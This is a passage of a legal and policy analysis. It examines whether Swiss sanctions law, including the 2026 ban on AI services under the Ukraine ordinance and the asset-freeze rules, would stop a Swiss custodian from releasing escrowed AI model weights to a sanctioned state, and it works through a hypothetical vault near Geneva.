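Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese clients paid a net 10 billion francs a year into Swiss accounts before 2022 and 4 billion a year afterwards, while net payments from Canadian clients fell from 10 billion to 8 billion. The fall of Credit Suisse and the weakening of banking secrecy would have affected both groups. The Chinese decline would be 4 billion larger than the Canadian one, and something specific to Chinese clients would have to explain that difference.

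China's own economy might still be the cause. The researcher could check this by looking at what Chinese clients paid into the same banks' Singapore branches. If those payments rose by about 4 billion, the clients had probably moved their money out of reach of Swiss sanctions. If they fell as well, the clients probably had less to invest. To find out whether states are moving assets for similar reasons, the World Gold Council could ask each central bank that moves gold which vault it took the gold from and why.

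## What the law would do to AI weights held in Switzerland

Swiss sanctions law would probably stop a custodian from handing AI weights to a sanctioned state. Since 2026 the Swiss ordinance on Ukraine has banned AI services to the Russian state and Russian companies, and its older rules on frozen property are broad enough to cover weights. But such rules bind a Swiss custodian only once Switzerland has adopted them, which took between four weeks and five months in 2025 and 2026. In some cases, a custodian could therefore release the weights before Swiss law prohibited it.

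### The ban on AI services

The EU banned AI services to Russia in its 19th sanctions package, adopted on 23 October 2025. According to the European Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025), the aim was to block Russian access to "advanced digital capabilities within the Union". The ban is in Article 5n of Regulation 833/2014. The law firm Steptoe summarises AI services as "access to models or platforms for training, fine-tuning, and inference". Training creates a model, fine-tuning adapts it to a particular use, and inference is running it. The ban applies to the Russian government and to every company or other body established in Russia. It names no individuals and does not protect anyone's property.

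Switzerland put the same ban into Article 28e of its ordinance. *Swiss sanctions against Russia* (Poskriakov, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) lists three newly banned kinds of service under letters (f) to (h) of the first paragraph: satellite services, AI services and high-performance computing. The AI ban is almost certainly letter (g), since a later paragraph allows exceptions to letter (f) for cooperation on space programmes.

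Switzerland's ban on certain AI services began on 27 March 2026, as Poskriakov and colleagues point out, although SECO had announced on 25 February that they were prohibited "from now on". Baker McKenzie's *Switzerland implements remainder of EU's 19th sanctions package against Russia* also gives 27 March as the start date for some of the new service bans. In the EU, the ban had applied since 25 November 2025, according to Ashurst's *Overview of the EU's 19th sanction package*. For the four months in between, a Swiss firm could lawfully sell a Russian company access to an AI model when a French firm could not.

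The definition plainly covers a company that runs a model and sells access over the internet. It less clearly covers a custodian, who hands over a file once and does nothing more. A lawyer for the recipient could argue that the handover is a delivery of property, not a service. But a regulator who wanted to keep a model from the Russian government would hardly forbid a subscription and allow a complete copy. SECO's *Support in interpreting sanctions* (2026) says that Swiss officials try to stay as close as possible to the EU's practice and are in contact with its authorities. If the EU decided that a handover counted as access, the Swiss authorities would probably agree.

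The argument about delivery would make little difference for a government recipient, because paragraph 7 of Article 28e requires SECO's authorisation for any service to the Russian government that the ordinance does not already ban. SECO consults the foreign and finance ministries and grants permission if the service is compatible with the aims of the sanctions. Storing a file is a service, so a Swiss vault that held weights for the Russian government would have needed permission from 26 February 2026 just to keep storing them.

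SECO can also license banned AI services for certain purposes, including humanitarian work, civil nuclear safety, systems critical to human health, and international open-source projects to which people in Russia contribute. A model that reads hospital scans might qualify, but a general-purpose model would be much harder to license because a government that had the weights could use them for other purposes too.

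### Whether weights are economic resources

An asset freeze, separate from the service ban, applies only to people and bodies on the sanctions list and to those they control. The ordinance divides their property into "assets", which are money, securities and other financial claims, and "economic resources", which are nearly everything else of value. The Swiss Federal Council defines economic resources as "assets of any kind, whether tangible or intangible, movable or immovable", and gives real estate and luxury goods as examples.

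The definition does not mention model weights, but they fit it easily. They are intangible and expensive to produce, and companies earn money by selling access to them. The English wording comes from an unofficial translation, but the German text in the Swiss Federal Council's *Verordnung über Massnahmen im Zusammenhang mit der Situation in der Ukraine* (2022) is just as broad.

Freezing a resource is milder than freezing money. A freeze on money prevents any use or management of it except routine administration by the bank, while a freeze on a resource only prevents the owner from using it to obtain money, goods or services, for example by selling it or renting it out. Under that wording, a listed businessman could keep living in a frozen villa but could not rent it out. A government that already had a copy of a model in its offices could perhaps argue that its own use of the model was similarly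 allowed.

That argument would not allow a custodian to release a copy to a listed body, because Article 15 also forbids anyone to make economic resources available to such a body, directly or indirectly, no matter who owns them. Under an escrow contract, the supplier or the custodian would probably own the copy until release, so the freeze might not cover it, but the custodian would still break the law by handing it over to a listed body.

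The custodian could not avoid the sanctions by acting as a trustee either. The ordinance bans Swiss firms from serving as trustees for certain Russian-linked trusts and any "similar legal institution". The main exception is for trusts whose settlor or beneficiary is a citizen or resident of Switzerland, the European Economic Area or Britain, and a foreign ministry probably could not be a citizen or resident.

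### A hypothetical vault near Geneva

In a hypothetical case, a Swiss company runs a vault near Geneva and holds two copies of a French company's best model, one for Turkey and one for Brazil. Each country may demand its copy if a French or EU order cuts off its service for more than thirty days. The EU then falls out with Turkey and puts the ministry entitled to the Turkish copy on its sanctions list. Switzerland later adopts the listing in a new ordinance with the same rules as the one on Ukraine.

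The French company must stop serving the ministry on the day of the EU listing, day 0, so Turkey can demand its copy on day 31. Whether Turkey gets it depends on how soon Switzerland acts. The table shows how long Switzerland took to follow the EU on Russia. The dates for 2025 and 2026 come from SECO announcements and, for the AI ban, from Poskriakov and colleagues.

| Measure | EU adopted it | Swiss measure took effect | Days |
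|---|---|---|---|
| First freezes | 23 and 25 February 2022 | 28 February 2022 | 5 and 3 |
| Listings, 19th package | 23 October 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 50 |
| Most other measures, 19th package | 23 October 2025 | 26 February 2026 | 126 |
| Ban on AI services | 23 October 2025 | 27 March 2026 | 155 |
| Listings, 20th package | 23 April 2026 | 22 May 2026 | 29 |
| Other measures, 20th package | 23 April 2026 | 20 August 2026 | 119 |

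If Switzerland acted as quickly as it did in February 2022, its freeze would take effect about four weeks before Turkey could demand its copy of the weights. At the pace of the May 2026 listings, the freeze would come only two days before. At the pace of December 2025, it would come nineteen days too late, and Swiss law would not stop the custodian from releasing the weights.

Turkey would have even more time if the EU banned AI services without listing the ministry. The EU gave its own firms 33 days before its ban against Russia applied. On that timetable, the service would stop on day 33 and Turkey could demand its copy on day 64. The Swiss ban would begin on day 155, which would leave Turkey three months to get the copy.

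Turkey would be unwise to count on a Swiss delay. Baker McKenzie expects long delays to recur, but they have come with routine sanctions packages in the fourth and fifth years of the war in Ukraine. Under the thirty-day clause, the EU would know the date by which it needed a Swiss freeze, and in 2022 the Federal Council imposed one in less than a week. A shorter waiting period, such as ten days, would improve Turkey's chances but make a needless release more likely.

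If the Swiss listing arrives in time, the custodian must block the Turkish copy and report it to SECO. This is simple if the beneficiary is the ministry itself, but if it is a state-owned company, the custodian first has to work out whether the ministry controls the company.

A cautious custodian would block the copy while it looked into this, and it could not easily reverse that decision. Under SECO's guidance, a holder that has reported property as frozen must consult SECO and explain its reasons before releasing it. The duty ends only when SECO decides that the freeze does not apply. The guidance is not legally binding, and SECO leaves the holder responsible for obeying the ordinance, which gives a custodian another reason to refuse when in doubt.

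Brazil has no dispute with the EU, but it could also lose access to its copy. Under SECO's guidance, a listed body that holds half of a company's shares counts as its owner. If the Turkish ministry and Brazil had each put up half of the vault company's capital, the freeze would cover everything the company owned, which might include Brazil's copy. Spreading the shares more widely would not fully solve the problem, because SECO generally adds up the holdings of different sanctioned owners. A vault company owned equally by five states would be frozen if the EU listed three of them.

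A listed body can also control a company without owning shares in it. According to the guidance, one sign of control is the ability to dispose of all or part of the company's property. If the vault company owned the copies it held, Turkey's right to demand one might meet that test. Giving Turkey a stronger right to the weights in the contract would then make it easier to argue that Turkey controlled the vault company.

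The company could try to show that Turkey had no real control. It could also ask SECO to approve "ring-fencing", a set of measures that shuts a sanctioned owner out of a Swiss firm's decisions so that the firm can keep working. But SECO must confirm in each case that the measures work, and Brazil would have to wait for that. Brazil would be safer insisting from the start that the depositors own no shares in the vault and that the vault does not own the copies.

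**The application for authorisation.** Turkey could ask SECO for an exception. SECO may release frozen economic resources in exceptional cases, and several of the permitted grounds look promising:

- to honour existing contracts;
- to carry out an arbitral award or a court decision;
- to prevent hardship;
- to safeguard Swiss interests;
- to prevent serious harm to health, safety or the environment.

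The escrow agreement is an existing contract, which the parties may have signed years before the quarrel, but the rules on money suggest that this might not help much. Someone who owes money to a listed person under an existing contract may pay it into the person's blocked account. The debtor then honours the contract without giving the listed person anything to spend. For weights, the equivalent would be delivery to a blocked store in Switzerland, which the vault already is.

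Turkey would have a better case if the model ran its ambulance dispatch, because a refusal could then put lives at risk. Even so, SECO would have to believe that Turkey would use the weights only for ambulances.

The ordinance also contains an automatic exception to the freeze for releases necessary to provide data-centre services in Switzerland or the European Economic Area. This would probably let the vault accept Turkey's storage fees and keep its machines running. It is hard to argue that the exception also covers sending a model to Ankara, because a data centre near Geneva does not need to do that to operate.

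Turkey could appeal against a refusal, but that could take years. The Russian billionaire's half-brother waited about three and a half years for SECO and the first court to rule.

Turkey might instead have written a foreign law and foreign arbitrators into the contract. It could then win an award in Singapore, for example, but would still have to enforce it in Geneva. On 13 March 2026 the Federal Supreme Court held that the sanctions on Russia are overriding mandatory law, which applies whatever law the parties have chosen, and that they can bar the enforcement of arbitral awards. Mondaq's *Swiss Federal Supreme Court holds Swiss Russia sanctions are overriding mandatory law* describes the ruling. SECO could still authorise a release to satisfy the award, so Turkey would again need SECO's authorisation.

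### The law of the supplier's country

The French company would have to obey EU law from the first day, despite any Swiss delays. It could not send Turkey an update, answer a technical question or supply a missing password, so a contract that required it to do anything at the moment of release would fail. The deposit would have to be complete in advance, with the weights, the software to run them, full instructions and a licence that took effect without a further signature.

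EU law could also restrict what the vault's staff may do. EU sanctions bind citizens of member states wherever they work, and many people who work in Geneva are French. A French engineer who sent the file to Ankara during the Swiss delay would break no Swiss law but could be prosecuted in France. The custodian would need enough staff who are not EU citizens to carry out a release.

A country that wanted an escrow for the best closed model would probably be dealing with an American company rather than the French supplier assumed above. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission by a European think tank, puts the models of Mistral, Europe's leading developer, 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese systems. Most of the leading Chinese models are free to download.

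American export rules can apply even when someone re-exports American technology from a third country. The US government could let a company deposit its weights in Geneva and later forbid the custodian to pass them on. The June 2026 order cut off allies too, so Turkey's good relations with the United States when it signed would not guarantee it access.

The United States can also punish a custodian that has broken no Swiss law. Poskriakov and colleagues warn Swiss firms about this in discussing two large Russian oil companies that the US Treasury put on its sanctions list in October 2025. Anyone who gives a listed company financial, material or technological support risks being added to the list. A copy of a leading AI model would surely count as technological support. If the Treasury listed the custodian, Swiss banks would probably close its accounts, and Brazil would have to find another.

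### Why delay costs more than it does with money

Frozen gold may be worth more when its owner gets it back several years later, but AI weights lose value during a freeze because other developers keep producing better models.

CFG cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months on average. If the copy in Geneva were the best closed model in the world on the day the EU cut Turkey off, Turkey could download an equally good open-weight model for free about three months later. The contract's thirty-day wait would use up a third of that lead even if everyone kept their promises, and a Swiss freeze of two more months would use up the rest.

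The computing power needed to train a replacement also falls over time. At the rate Woodward and Rogoyski cite, matching the frozen model after four years would take one sixty-fourth of the computing power originally used to train it.

SECO and the courts could therefore deprive Turkey of the weights by delay, without deciding against it. If Turkey won after two years, it would receive a file it no longer wanted, whereas a bank client who won after the same delay would still get the money.

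The copy would probably stay useful for longer than three months. That figure is an average on a general index, and the gap can be wider on particular tasks, as it was in the simulated network attacks of July 2026. A ministry that has built its software around one model would also need that model at least until it could move to another, which might take half a year. An ageing copy would be valuable during that time, but it would be most useful in the first weeks after the cut-off, when a freeze would do the most harm.

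CFG adds that the leading companies' advantage lies increasingly in what surrounds the weights, such as the systems for running a model, its safety tools and the ability to improve all of these quickly. Open-weight models come without them, and the copy in the vault would too, unless the contract also required the company to deposit its tools. Even then, nobody would be updating them.

Turkey could avoid the custodian by storing a free open-weight model in Ankara. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it. CFG regards this mainly as a danger, since criminals can keep their copies too, but for Turkey it would be the main attraction. CFG also warns that Europeans who rely on Chinese open-weight models would swap one dependency for another, though this is true only of future versions.

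### What a treaty exemption would need

Supporters of a Swiss vault could reply that a treaty like the one that protects the Bank for International Settlements would shield it from all these rules, but immunity alone would leave some gaps.

Under the Ukraine ordinance, SECO may release frozen property when an international organisation with immunities needs it for its official activities, and may license banned AI services for such an organisation's work in Russia. Both provisions leave the decision to SECO, so a vault with this status might still have to apply for permission. Turkey could argue that a treaty overrides an ordinance, and it might well be right, but it would have to do so in court, and the weights would become more outdated during the case.

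To avoid this, the Federal Council would need to write an automatic exception. Article 15 already has some for publicly funded humanitarian work, Swiss embassies and data centres, and nobody has to apply to use them. An exception for the vault would have to cover the service ban and the authorisation rule in Article 28e as well as the freeze. Otherwise, the custodian could lawfully release a frozen file but break the law on AI services by doing so. Switzerland also has a separate ordinance for each sanctions regime, including those on Belarus, Iran and Syria. The government would have to include the exception in each new ordinance, which it would be drafting during the quarrel.

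The Federal Council can also remove an exception as easily as it adds one. It rewrote Article 28e on 25 February 2026, and most of the changes took effect the next day. Turkey would therefore want the exemption in the Embargo Act itself, which only parliament can amend. Opponents could then force a national vote by collecting 50,000 signatures. They would have an easy campaign, because the bill would guarantee access to advanced AI for governments the EU had sanctioned.

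If the exemption survived all this, it would bind Switzerland and the other parties to the treaty. If the EU had not signed, it could leave the existing copies alone but forbid European companies to deposit new models in a Swiss vault. Turkey's copy would be legally secure, but the French company could not replace it with a newer one. The EU already does something similar with goods. In August 2026 Switzerland followed the EU in using what SECO calls the Anti-Circumvention Tool, and banned exports of certain sensitive goods to Kyrgyzstan to keep them from reaching Russia.
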